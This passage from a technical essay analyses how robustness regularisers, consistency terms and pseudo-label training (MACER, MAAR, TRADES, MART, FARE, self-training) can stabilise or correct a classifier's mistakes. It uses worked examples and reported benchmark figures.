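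The regulariser rewards the average margin, but it counts a point's margin only if the prediction is right, and caps it at τ so that a few distant points can't dominate the average. For a linear classifier with two classes, the reward is the signed margin clipped to the range from 0 to τ. The reward is 0 for every misclassified point, however far it is from the boundary, so the term has no gradient there and only the supervised loss can correct the mistake.

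Wu and Yu also prove that the combined objective is Fisher-consistent for any weight on the regulariser, provided the supervised loss meets some mild conditions. This means that with unlimited data and no restrictions on the classifier, minimising the objective gives a classifier that assigns each input to its more probable class. For example, suppose an input belongs to class +1 with probability 0.7, and τ = 1. Predicting +1 with a margin of at least 1 gives an average reward of 0.7, while predicting −1 with the same margin gives 0.3, so the reward favours the more probable class.

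The theorem is a limited safeguard, because an unsigned reward would also satisfy it. That reward would be 1 for either prediction, and the supervised loss, which favours +1, would decide between them. Fisher consistency concerns only where the lowest point lies, so it doesn't rule out a local minimum on the way there, like the one at 20% in the dog example. Ignoring misclassified examples helps during gradient descent, because the regulariser no longer pushes them deeper into the wrong class.

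### A switch on the certified radius

MACER applies a similar rule to randomized smoothing. Zhai and colleagues start from the certified error at a radius ε, which is one minus the certified accuracy. An example can fail in two ways, and they can't happen together:

certified error = [wrong] + [right, but radius below ε],

where each bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. If a classifier gets 70 of 100 images right and 50 of those have a large enough radius, its certified error is 30 + 20 = 50 images.

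The brackets have no useful slope, so MACER replaces each with a loss that gradient descent can lower. For the first it uses the cross-entropy. (Strictly, this is an upper bound only after division by ln 2, since a wrong prediction can have a loss as low as 0.69.) For the second it uses

λ · max(0, ε + ε̃ − R) · [right],

where R is the certified radius and ε̃ is a small extra distance. When the prediction is right and R is below ε, the middle factor is more than ε̃, so the product is at least 1 as long as λ is at least 1/ε̃. The switch, [right], comes directly from the second kind of error.

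The effect of removing the switch depends on how the program computes the radius. MACER's training formula compares the true class with its strongest rival, so the radius is negative when the prediction is wrong. Removing only the switch would therefore produce a signed penalty similar to the one Croce and colleagues use. A certification program instead computes the radius for whichever class ranks first, so using that radius without the switch would make the penalty a top-class term.

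With MACER's settings for CIFAR-10 at a noise level of s = 0.5, the penalty for two classes is max(0, 8 − 2Φ⁻¹(pA)). Suppose that the photograph of the dog has an average probability of 0.731 for cat and 0.269 for dog under noise, and that both losses use these probabilities. Without the switch, as the probability of cat rises, the penalty would fall at a rate of about 6.1 and the cross-entropy would rise at a rate of 3.7, so gradient descent would make the prediction more confidently "cat" until the two rates balanced at about 94% for cat. With the switch, the penalty doesn't apply to this photograph, and the cross-entropy moves the prediction towards "dog".

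The table below compares the approaches for a single point, with all targets, caps and constants set to 1. It lists 1 minus Wu and Yu's reward, so that lower is better in every column.

| Signed margin | Unsigned penalty | Signed penalty | Deep Defense | Capped margin, correct points only | Penalty with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 2 | 2.72 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.65 | 1 | 0 |
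| −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.11 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the penalty jumps when a mistake becomes a correct prediction, by 8 at MACER's settings. The dog photograph has a total loss of 1.31 while it is wrong and about 8.69 when it is barely right, and the loss doesn't drop below 1.31 again until the dog's probability reaches about 99.96%. Gradient descent crosses the boundary anyway because it follows only the local slope, which doesn't reflect the jump. An optimiser that checked the total loss before accepting a step might well reject the step that corrects the mistake. The capped margin of Wu and Yu avoids this problem because it is continuous at the boundary.

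### Mistakes that training neglects

A switch keeps the robustness term from rewarding mistakes, but the term still affects training on correct examples, which share parameters with the misclassified ones. Whether this harms the misclassified examples depends on the baseline MACER is compared with. In Zhai and colleagues' own tests on CIFAR-10 at s = 0.5, MACER reached 66% accuracy, compared with 65% for plain training on noisy images, and its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 53%, compared with 41%.

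Sun and colleagues compared MACER with a stronger baseline, plain training with four noisy copies of each image, and got a less favourable result. At s = 1, the baseline's accuracy was 51.5% and MACER's was 39.5%. At a radius of 1, MACER did better, with 28.9% certified compared with 23.8% for the baseline. MACER's average certified radius was also larger (0.760 compared with 0.534), so anyone who looked only at that score would have missed the 12-point loss in accuracy.

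Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in other specialised methods for randomized smoothing. Compared with plain training, these methods left more images with a true-class probability near 1 under noise, but also more near 0. One reason may be the size of the gradients. In plain training, the gradient norm averaged 22.7 for images with a true-class probability below one half and 10.1 for the easier images. In CAT-RS, a 2023 method that applies different losses to easy and hard images, the averages were 7.1 for the hard images and 30.5 for the easy ones.

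To test the idea, Sun and colleagues discarded the hardest images partway through training, so even the supervised loss stopped acting on them. At s = 1, this raised the average certified radius from 0.534 to 0.665 but lowered accuracy from 51.5% to 46.8%. But at s = 0.5, accuracy rose from 65.7% to 68.4%. Dropping some of the images a model gets wrong can evidently help it on the others, perhaps because heavy noise makes some images impossible to learn.

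### Making mistakes stable on purpose

One experiment comes close to testing the failure directly, because it rewards stability specifically where the network is wrong. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) starts from COLT, a training method that Balunovic and Vechev published earlier that year. COLT trains a network one layer at a time. At each layer, it searches for harmful perturbations within a region that contains everything an attacker could produce at that layer, and trains on them with the true labels.

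When the network misclassifies an image, Misclassification Aware Training (MAT) replaces the true label with the network's own output and trains perturbed copies of the image to match it. MAT uses these pseudo-labels only where they are known to be wrong. As Xu and colleagues write the objective, it uses the true label of such an image only to identify the mistake, so only training on other images can push the prediction towards the right answer, through the shared parameters.

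On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 2/255, the "verified error" fell sharply compared with COLT, but so did accuracy. The appendix defines verified error as the share of correctly classified training images that become wrong under perturbation. Images the model already misclassifies are left out, so a lower verified error doesn't necessarily mean a more robust model. Despite its name, the measure also relies on a search for adversarial examples, not a proof.

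This measure can fall without any gain in robustness. Suppose a network gets 80 of 100 images right and an attack changes 20 of those 80, for a verified error of 25%. If further training turns 15 of the 20 fragile images into mistakes, 65 images are still right and the attack changes 5 of them. The verified error is now 7.7%, yet the number of images that are right and withstand the attack is 60 both before and after. Since Xu and colleagues give no certified accuracy for MAT, we can't tell from their curves how much of the drop came about this way. The curves do show the loss of accuracy one would expect from training a network on its own mistakes.

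Their argument for stabilising mistakes is that when an image is misclassified, COLT's loss pulls its perturbed copies towards the true label while the network's output for the image itself is a different class. This makes the output less stable around the image, which they say reduces the network's certified robustness. This instability does occur, but it is normally part of correcting the mistake, because the decision boundary has to cross the ball of perturbed copies before it reaches the image at the centre. A stable mistake also adds nothing to certified accuracy, so stabilising one can only help on other images, through the shared parameters.

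There does seem to be such a benefit, as a gentler version of the method shows. Misclassification Aware Adversarial Regularization (MAAR) keeps the true label in the supervised loss for every image. It adds a consistency term based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence and multiplies it by one minus the probability of the true class. The dog photograph would have a weight of 0.731, and an image with 99% on the true class would have a weight of 0.01. (MART, a related method for adversarial training, weights its consistency term in the same way.)

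At 2/255, MAAR had 77.7% accuracy and 62.8% certified accuracy, compared with 80.0% and 58.6% for COLT. (Elsewhere the paper gives COLT's certified accuracy as 59.6%.) A wrong prediction on a test image counts as a failure, so extra mistakes can't inflate these figures. With the same consistency weight on every image, certified accuracy was 60.8%, which suggests that the focus on mistakes added about 2 points. This may be because a network whose output varies less everywhere is easier to certify. But MAAR's error rate on the test images was also 2.3 percentage points higher than COLT's, and Xu and colleagues don't report how stable its mistakes were.

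### How to count stable mistakes

Accuracy and certified accuracy aren't enough to calculate what share of mistakes are stable. Researchers would also have to report stability, the share of all predictions, right or wrong, that provably don't change within the radius. Subtracting certified accuracy from stability and dividing the result by the error rate gives the share of mistakes that are stable.

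The first two classifiers in the next table are invented, and the third always predicts the same class on a test set with ten equally common classes.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Stability | Certified accuracy | Stability among mistakes | "Verified error" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 65% | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 75% | 80% | 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Constant answer | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% | 0% |

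A and B have the same accuracy, certified accuracy and verified error, but B's mistakes are four times as likely to be stable. The constant classifier has the best possible verified error. (For simplicity, the last column assumes that an attack succeeds on every correct prediction that isn't provably stable.)

Measuring stability among the mistakes also requires no new theory. The certification procedure that Xu and colleagues describe stops as soon as a prediction is found to be wrong. It would have to continue and try to certify the predicted class instead of the true one, which takes more computing time.

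The difference matters in use because a smoothed classifier can catch an unstable mistake by abstaining, which it does when its votes are too close to call. Cohen and colleagues tested one on ImageNet with 100 noisy samples per image. It was right on 65% of the images, wrong on 23% and abstained on 12%. On most of the images where it abstained, the wrong class would have won with many more samples. With 10,000 samples it abstained on only 4%, so the extra samples probably turned more abstentions into wrong answers than into right ones. The wrong answers on the 23% were stable enough under noise to pass the vote, so looking for abstentions would not have caught them.

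Sun and colleagues recommend publishing the whole distribution of the true class's probability under noise. This would reveal a method that abandons hard images, because their true-class probabilities would cluster near zero. It still wouldn't fully identify the stable mistakes. A true-class probability of 2% could mean a stable mistake, in which one wrong class gets the other 98% of the votes, or an unstable one, in which nine wrong classes share them.

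### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The results for COLT and MAAR are now mainly of historical interest. The leading deterministic methods are based on interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit in the network, layer by layer. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) illustrates IBP with the function 2 − max(0, x₁ + x₂), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The sum lies between −2 and 2 and its positive part lies between 0 and 2, so the output also lies between 0 and 2.

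These methods avoid the problem of the unsigned margin because their loss uses the true label throughout. They compute lower bounds on the true class's score minus each rival's score and apply the cross-entropy to those bounds. If the dog's score minus the cat's lies between −1.5 and −0.5 for every allowed perturbation, the prediction is a stable mistake, and the loss is ln(1 + e^1.5), or 1.70. If the difference lies between −1.5 and 0.5, the mistake is unstable, but the loss is the same because the lower bound is the same. The loss falls only when that bound rises, so making a mistake stable does not reduce it.

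SABR applies interval bounds to a small box around an adversarial example instead of the whole range of perturbations. MTL-IBP mixes the interval loss with an ordinary adversarial loss. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned both methods, along with older ones, for accuracy and certified accuracy at the same time. The table gives CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy first and certified accuracy second.

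| Method | Results from | Perturbation 2/255 | Perturbation 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| COLT | Xu and colleagues | 80.0% / 58.6% | 51.3% / 26.7% |
| MAAR | Xu and colleagues | 77.7% / 62.8% | 47.6% / 29.8% |
| IBP | Xu and colleagues | 58.0% / 47.8% | 47.8% / 24.9% |
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 71.4% / 55.5% | 52.6% / 35.1% |
| MTL-IBP | Mao and colleagues | 78.8% / 64.4% | 54.3% / 35.4% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.9% / 64.5% | 54.2% / 35.3% |
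| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 82.0% / 64.1% | 54.9% / 35.0% |

The papers use different networks and certification programs, so the 2020 rows aren't strictly comparable with the later ones. Even so, the two IBP rows show how much a baseline can change. In 2020, MAAR's certified accuracy at 8/255 was 4.9 points higher than IBP's. With a different network and better training, IBP now scores 5.3 points higher than MAAR did.

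At 2/255, SABR's certified accuracy is less than 2 points above MAAR's, but its accuracy on unaltered images is much better. At 8/255, the newer methods are hardly better than well-tuned IBP, and Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger perturbations has stalled. They also warn that the published figures, including most of their own, are too high because researchers choose the settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on separate validation images instead, every method did worse at 2/255.

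Current benchmarks still don't count stable mistakes. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, Mao and colleagues report that 78.8% of test images are classified correctly, 67.7% withstand their attacks and 64.4% are certified, but they don't report how many of the wrong predictions on the other 21.2% are stable. They also find that networks trained with different certified methods make many of the same mistakes, so comparing their answers would miss many mistakes.

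## Consistency terms and the supervised loss beside them

MACER applies its robustness term only to examples the model classifies correctly. TRADES, the adversarial training method from Zhang and colleagues, applies its robustness term to every example, although its derivation starts from nearly the same split of the robust error.

The robust error is the sum of the natural error and the boundary error because the unperturbed original is itself within the attacker's budget. A misclassified example therefore always counts, while a correctly classified one counts only if some perturbation changes the prediction:

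robust error = [wrong] + [right, but some perturbation changes the prediction].

To get an objective that gradient descent can lower, Zhang and colleagues remove the label from the second bracket by dropping the word "right", then replace both brackets with smooth losses.

With several classes, training minimises

cross-entropy(p(x), y) + λ · max KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)),

where p(x) stands for the output probabilities, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the maximum runs over all copies x′ within the budget. (Zhang and colleagues write the weight as 1/λ. Here λ is the weight itself, as before.) The search for the worst copy starts from a slightly noisy version of x, because at x itself the divergence is zero and has no slope to follow.

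Zhang and colleagues remark that the second term doesn't depend on the label, so unlabelled images can help to estimate it.

### What the term does to a mistake

The two-class photograph of the dog has z = −1 and 26.9% on dog. If an attacker can shift z by up to 1 in either direction, a copy at z = −2 has 11.9% on dog and a divergence of 0.083 from the original, and a copy at z = 0 has 50% on dog and a divergence of 0.111. The search picks the copy at z = 0 because its divergence is larger. That copy has the higher probability on dog, and the term penalises its difference from the original, wrong prediction.

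Per unit of λ, gradient descent then lowers the copy's z at a rate of 0.231 and raises the original's at a rate of 0.197. The prediction on the copy moves toward the wrong answer, while the prediction on the original becomes less confident in it. A top-class term would have made the prediction on the original more confident.

The difference is easiest to see by scaling all the scores up or down:

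| z of the photograph | z of the copy | Top-class term | Consistency term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.474 | 0.030 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.313 | 0.111 |
| −2 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.328 |

An undecided network has the worst possible top-class term but a perfect consistency term. Any network that gives every input the same mixture of probabilities also has a perfect consistency term, whatever the mixture is. A consistency term on its own therefore rewards a network for ignoring its input. In the example with alternating stripes, Zhang and colleagues note that TRADES tends towards a classifier that labels every input positive as the weight on the consistency term grows.

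A consistency term can also trap a mistake. If the photograph and its copy depend on the same parameters, their scores rise and fall together, and the two rates above nearly cancel. This leaves a push of 0.035 towards "cat" per unit of λ, compared with 0.269 for the top-class term. With the cross-entropy alongside, a trap appears only when λ exceeds about 18, whereas the threshold is 1 for the top-class term and 3.59 for the entropy penalty. The consistency threshold depends heavily on how far the attacker can shift z. If perturbations can shift it by 3 instead of 1, the threshold drops to about 2.7.

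It also depends on the coding choice that mattered for soft bootstrapping, which is whether the program holds the original's output constant during each step. If it does, only the copy moves, the upward push of 0.197 disappears, and with a shift of 1 the threshold falls from 18 to about 2.2.

### Versions that also sharpen

Some consistency terms reward confidence. In the two-class theory behind TRADES, the second term is a decreasing function of f(x)·f(x′), where f is the score whose sign gives the prediction. Even when the copy is identical to the original, the term falls as f moves away from zero in either direction, so it is in effect a top-class term applied to the worst copy. For several classes, Zhang and colleagues use the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which also rewards confidence. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) give the Kullback–Leibler version above, which does not reward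 confidence, in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*.

*Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) describes an older relative of TRADES, designed for accuracy from few labels rather than defence against attackers. The method holds the model's current output constant as a "virtual" label and uses an approximation that takes little compute to find the input direction that most changes the output. Miyato and colleagues argue that the virtual label is reasonable because the model should be close to the truth when there are many labelled examples. That is an assumption about the starting point, and it fails on the examples that the model gets wrong. The basic method doesn't sharpen predictions, but the version with their best semi-supervised results adds an entropy penalty, which does.

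For randomized smoothing, *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (Jeong and Shin, 2020) starts from the same split of the certified error as MACER, but drops the condition that the prediction is right, as TRADES does. Its consistency term averages the model's outputs on several noisy copies of an image and takes the cross-entropy of each copy's output against that average. This cross-entropy equals a Kullback–Leibler divergence plus the entropy of the average.

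The entropy can easily make up most of the term. If two noisy copies of the dog photograph have 20% and 34% on dog, the average is 27% and the term is 0.596, of which 0.583 is entropy. When a wrong prediction is already fairly stable across noisy copies, the term is therefore almost a pure entropy penalty. Jeong and Shin mostly use weights of 10 and 20, far above the 3.59 at which that penalty creates a trap in the two-class example, provided that the gradient passes through the average. In a real network, correctly classified neighbours may still correct the prediction for the photograph.

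Jeong and Shin included the entropy because, with the plain divergence or a squared difference between outputs, large weights often pushed the predictions too close to uniform. Sharpening prevents that but still allows the other kind of collapse. In their tests on handwritten digits, a weight of 40 often produced a classifier that was stable enough to have the largest certifiable radius on every input but was no more accurate than chance. They consider this a desirable property in a term meant to trade accuracy for robustness.

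At moderate weights the term works well. These are their CIFAR-10 results at s = 0.5:

| Weight | Accuracy | Certified at radius 0.5 | Certified at radius 1 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 0.525 |
| 10 | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 0.725 |
| 20 | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 0.737 |

Raising the weight from 0 to 10 lowers accuracy by about 1 point. Raising it from 10 to 20 lowers accuracy by almost 6 more points and also lowers the certified accuracy at radius 0.5, but the average certified radius still increases.

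### What the supervised loss contributes

Zhang and colleagues varied the weight on the consistency term in TRADES and kept the supervised loss unchanged. The next table shows their results on CIFAR-10. Boundary error is accuracy on clean images minus accuracy under attack.

| Weight λ | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 8.7% | 64.8% |
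| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% | 12.1% | 46.4% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 13.0% | 42.3% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 14.8% | 37.0% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 18.3% | 31.1% |

Raising the weight to 0.4 is an excellent trade-off, adding 15 points of robust accuracy while lowering accuracy by 3.4. Raising it from 2 to 5 lowers the boundary error by another 5.9 points but raises the natural error by 3.5, so robust accuracy gains only 2.4. Some of that fall in boundary error may come from fragile correct predictions becoming mistakes. On handwritten digits, where there are few mistakes to begin with, the same overall increase in weight, from 0.1 to 5, lowered accuracy by only 0.25 points.

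TRADES can also look more robust than it is. Li and colleagues trained it repeatedly on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, changing only the random seed. In a normal run, accuracy was 24.4% under a ten-step gradient attack and 20.3% under AutoAttack, a stronger suite of attacks. In an unstable run, the figures were 28.7% and 10.4%, so choosing between the runs by the first test alone would have meant picking the worse one. The cause is gradient masking: the loss surface becomes too rugged for attacks to follow its slope. In their tests, this was most common at low weights. With a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, it affected all ten runs at a weight of 1 and one run in ten at a weight of 6.

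Removing labels also weakens the supervised loss. Uesato and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with many unlabelled images and varied the number of labels. Accuracy under attack was 54.1% with 4,000 labels, 51.9% with 2,000 and 47.7% with 1,000. The last figure is still 15 points higher than the accuracy with 4,000 labels and no unlabelled images.

A supervised loss on some images doesn't necessarily protect the others. When Uesato and colleagues let the gradient pass through both outputs of the consistency term, the network learned to give a uniform output on the unlabelled images. It still did well on the labelled training images, but its test accuracy was close to chance, even without an attack. The same version worked fine when every image had a label. They list this among observations they examined less carefully, but one would expect it from the table of scaled scores. The network was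 flexible enough to satisfy the supervised loss on one set of images and the consistency term on the other.

Holding the network's output on the original constant was one way to prevent this. An attack usually finds a copy on which the network is less confident than on the original. If the gradient also flows through the output on the original, training makes that output less confident too. With a constant target, only the output on the copy moves. The constant target therefore protects the network from drifting into uninformative predictions, but it also makes the dog photograph more likely to stay stuck on a wrong prediction.

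### Online and fixed targets

The other fix that Uesato and colleagues found was to take the target from an earlier model. In this method, called fixed targets, they first trained an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, used it once to assign a pseudo-label to every unlabelled image, and then ran adversarial training as if those labels were true. They compared it with online targets, where each perturbed copy has to match the network's own current output, as in TRADES.

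On CIFAR-10, with 4,000 labels and 32,000 unlabelled images, training with online targets gave about 45% accuracy under attack. Fixed targets did significantly better, and using both gave the 54.1%. On photographs of house numbers, online and fixed targets did about equally well. Even online targets beat virtual adversarial training, by 6.4 points on CIFAR-10, probably because the training used a ten-step attack instead of a one-step attack.

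The dog photograph shows what a fixed target changes. Suppose that the earlier model called it a cat, and that training combines the cross-entropy against "dog" with λ times the cross-entropy against "cat". The slope is now

(1 + λ)p − 1

on both sides of the decision boundary, whereas for the top-class term this formula holds only on the wrong side. There is no peak at the boundary and only one resting point, p = 1/(1 + λ), whatever the starting value.

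This breaks the feedback, because a network that drifts towards a wrong answer halfway through training doesn't change its own target. But the earlier model's mistake is now part of the objective. With λ = 4, a network that starts with 90% on dog ends with 20%, while under the top-class term it would have kept the right answer. An unlabelled photograph has no cross-entropy term against "dog", so only similar images can pull the prediction back.

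Uesato and colleagues tested how much the inherited errors matter by varying the earlier model's error rate between 7% and 48%. In ordinary training on that model's pseudo-labels, each additional 10 points of error lowered accuracy by about 8 points, so the new network copied most of the mistakes. Accuracy under attack was far less sensitive. It hardly changed up to an error rate of 23%, and at 48% it was still 6.3 points higher than without unlabelled images.

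They suggest that the unlabelled images mainly make the network stable and do little to teach it the classes. The results fit that explanation, but there may also be a less favourable one. A network that fails on about half of the images under attack would probably have failed on many of the mislabelled ones anyway, so wrong labels on those images do not lower its robust accuracy. Nobody measured how stable the mistakes inherited from the wrong labels became.

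Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, are more concerned about wrong pseudo-labels. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, more accurate pseudo-labels clearly improved both accuracy and robust accuracy, and inaccurate ones did more harm as the number of unlabelled images grew. A network that repeatedly relabelled images with its own confident predictions produced better pseudo-labels than a fixed earlier model, but once it had confidently mislabelled an image, the error stayed in the training set. Two networks that learned from each other did better still, until they became so similar that neither could correct the other. The final method trains each network on the other's adversarial examples to keep the two from becoming too similar.

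An imperfect earlier model can still be a useful anchor. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) prove this for linear regression without noise. In a small case of their argument, the true rule is y = x₁, and the inputs have mean zero and are uncorrelated, with variance 1 for x₁ and 9 for x₂. An earlier model that predicts 0 everywhere has a mean squared error of 1. Adding one correct example, x = (1, 1) with y = 1, can make the model worse, because the solution with the smallest weights that fits it is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, whose error is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5.

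If we instead choose the rule that fits the example while keeping its predictions on unlabelled inputs as close as possible to the first model's, we get 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂, with an error of only 0.1. So adversarial training can lose accuracy even when every label is right, and some of the accuracy lost in TRADES may come from something other than its label-free term. Staying close to the first model helps here even though that model is wrong almost everywhere, because the new example supplies what it lacks. But when an earlier classifier predicts "cat" for an unlabelled image of a dog, there is no such example to correct the error.

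### More consistency on the mistakes

MAAR makes the consistency term strongest where the network is wrong. MART, which Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples*, does the same for adversarial training. MART works, although this weighting seems odd given the discussion above.

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, a small network had misclassified 13% of its training images. Retraining it with those images left unperturbed sharply reduced its final robustness, but leaving an equal number of correctly classified images unperturbed made little difference. Adding a consistency term helped on both groups, and more on the misclassified images. This makes some sense, because if an image is classified correctly, any change in the prediction is an error that the supervised loss on perturbed copies already penalises, while on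 a misclassified image the consistency term adds something new.

MART's loss for each image is

B(x′) + λ · (1 − p_y(x)) · KL(p(x) ‖ p(x′)),

where p_y is the probability of the true class. B is the cross-entropy on the perturbed copy plus a second penalty, which grows with the probability of the strongest wrong class. The true label appears in three places: in B, in the factor 1 − p_y(x), and in the attack, which looks for the copy on which the cross-entropy is highest.

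The choice of attack affects which way the consistency term pulls the copy. For the dog photograph at z = −1, the label-free search in TRADES found the copy that looked more like a dog. MART's attack finds the one at z = −2, which looks even more like a cat, so the consistency term pulls the copy back towards the less wrong original. With λ = 5, B raises the copy's z at a rate of 1.76, and the consistency term raises it by another 0.55 while lowering the original's by 0.64. If the two scores move together, the net push is 1.67 towards "dog". Without B it would be 0.09 towards "cat", so B, the label-based loss, corrects the mistake, while the consistency term mostly keeps the two scores close.

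Wang and colleagues' ablation, which removed or replaced parts of the method, supports this. Robustness fell significantly when they removed the factor 1 − p_y(x), the divergence, or both. It also fell substantially when they replaced B with plain cross-entropy or applied B to the unperturbed image instead of the copy. In the latter case the network overfitted badly late in training. Replacing the label-based attack with one that maximises the divergence, as TRADES does, brought no benefit.

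With the same medium-sized network on CIFAR-10, MART reached 83.1% accuracy and 55.6% under a 20-step attack, compared with 82.9% and 50.3% for TRADES. On a much larger network, the best robust accuracies were closer, at 58.6% for MART and 56.4% for TRADES. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of MART's focus on mistakes, because the two methods also differ in the supervised loss and the attack used in training.

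Wang and colleagues also extended MART to unlabelled images, using pseudo-labels from an earlier model in place of true labels. With 100,000 extra images, it reached 61.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 59.4% for the combined method of Uesato and colleagues. But with pseudo-labels, the factor 1 − p_y(x) is large wherever the network disagrees with the earlier model, including on images where the network is right and the earlier model was wrong. On those images, both parts of the loss push the network back toward the earlier model's mistake.

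### Vision-language encoders

Since 2024 much of the work on label-free robustness has moved to CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts. CLIP turns images and texts into lists of numbers called embeddings, so that the embeddings of a picture and its description point in similar directions. To classify a photograph, it compares the photograph's embedding with those of "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on. This works for classes that nobody chose before training, but a tiny perturbation can make it fail completely.

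Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, make the image encoder robust with a method called FARE, which needs no labels. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ₀, and trains a new one, φ, to minimise

max ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

over the perturbed copies x′. This is a consistency term with a fixed target. A constant output no longer brings it to zero, because φ₀ gives different images different embeddings, so it can work without a supervised loss beside it.

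In exchange, the new encoder largely keeps the old one's predictions. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if an image's embedding has length L and moves by a distance D, its similarity to any text changes by at most 2D/L, which is 0.1 when L = 10 and D = 0.5. In that case, if the original encoder scored "cat" above "dog" by more than 0.2, the new one does too, whether or not the picture shows a cat. They present this as a guarantee that the encoder keeps its abilities, but it also guarantees that the encoder keeps any mistakes made by a wide enough margin.

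The table compares FARE with TeCoA, an earlier method that uses adversarial training with class labels. Both methods use ImageNet images for training, with perturbations of up to 4/255, the same budget as the attacks in the table. The last two columns are averages over 13 other datasets.

| Encoder | ImageNet | ImageNet, attacked | Other datasets | Other datasets, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
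| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA (labels) | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 31.9% |
| FARE (no labels) | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 32.4% |

Using the labels raises robust accuracy on ImageNet itself by 11 points. On other datasets, FARE, which doesn't use them, is 7 points more accurate and about equally robust, because it doesn't fit the encoder to ImageNet's classes.

FARE's small lead over TeCoA in the robust average comes almost entirely from its stability on one of the 13 datasets, a task that neither model can do. The dataset consists of tissue images in two equally common classes, and the original CLIP scores 52.0% on it, barely better than guessing. FARE scores 50.0% without an attack and 50.2% under attack, about what a model would score by giving every image the same answer. TeCoA falls from 50.0% to 44.0% under attack. Without this dataset, the robust averages are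 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

Later methods differ mainly in the target. *Sim-CLIP* (2024) trains the embeddings of the original and perturbed images to point in the same direction. It holds each embedding constant in turn while updating the other, much as Uesato and colleagues held the online target constant. The paper reports better robustness than earlier versions of CLIP.

Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, argue that class labels make the encoder overfit to the training classes, but that training without any text misses much of what a picture contains. Their method keeps a label-free objective and adds detailed captions, which steer the search for perturbations away from everything they describe. Across 16 datasets not used in training, average accuracy without an attack was 43.3% for TeCoA, 50.3% for FARE and 51.6% for the new method, which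 was also the most robust on 12 of the 16. The captions came from another vision-language model, so they are also pseudo-labels and can be wrong, but they don't necessarily repeat CLIP's mistakes.

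## What the starting point decides

FARE trains its encoder towards a frozen copy of a working encoder. A model that instead trains towards its own current output has no fixed target, and its starting state can determine which answer it ends with. For two clusters of points, a short calculation gives the exact result.

### One step on two clusters

Self-training means labelling inputs with the current classifier, training on those pseudo-labels, and repeating. Suppose points of class +1 lie around a centre μ and points of class −1 around −μ, with |μ| = 2 and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. The two classes are equally common. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, where w is a unit vector at an angle θ to μ. For a point of class +1, w·x has mean a = 2 cos θ and standard deviation 1, so the classifier's accuracy is Φ(a). Accuracy is highest when w points along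 μ, where it is Φ(2), or 97.7%.

The simplest training rule takes the mean of pseudo-label times input as the new direction. Replacing x with −x also flips its pseudo-label, so both classes contribute the same mean and it's enough to work with class +1. Splitting x into μ and noise gives

new direction = [2Φ(a) − 1]μ + 2φ(a)w,

where φ is the standard normal density. The bracket is the share of correct pseudo-labels minus the share of wrong ones. The second part comes from the noise. A point that noise has pushed along w tends to get the matching pseudo-label, so the old direction partly confirms itself.

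At θ = 60°, a is 1, the bracket is 0.683 and 2φ(a) is 0.484. The new direction has a component of 0.683 × 2 + 0.484 × 0.5 = 1.607 along μ and 0.484 × 0.866 = 0.419 perpendicular to it, so it is 14.6° from μ.

| Starting angle | Accuracy | Weight on μ | Weight on w | New angle | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 84% | 0.683 | 0.484 | 15° | 97% |
| 89° | 51% | 0.028 | 0.797 | 85° | 57% |
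| 90° | 50% | 0 | 0.798 | 90° | 50% |
| 120° | 16% | −0.683 | 0.484 | 165° | 3% |

A second step from 15° brings the angle below 1°. Training from 120° mirrors this. Most of the pseudo-labels are wrong, so the weight on μ is negative and training makes the classifier almost perfectly wrong.

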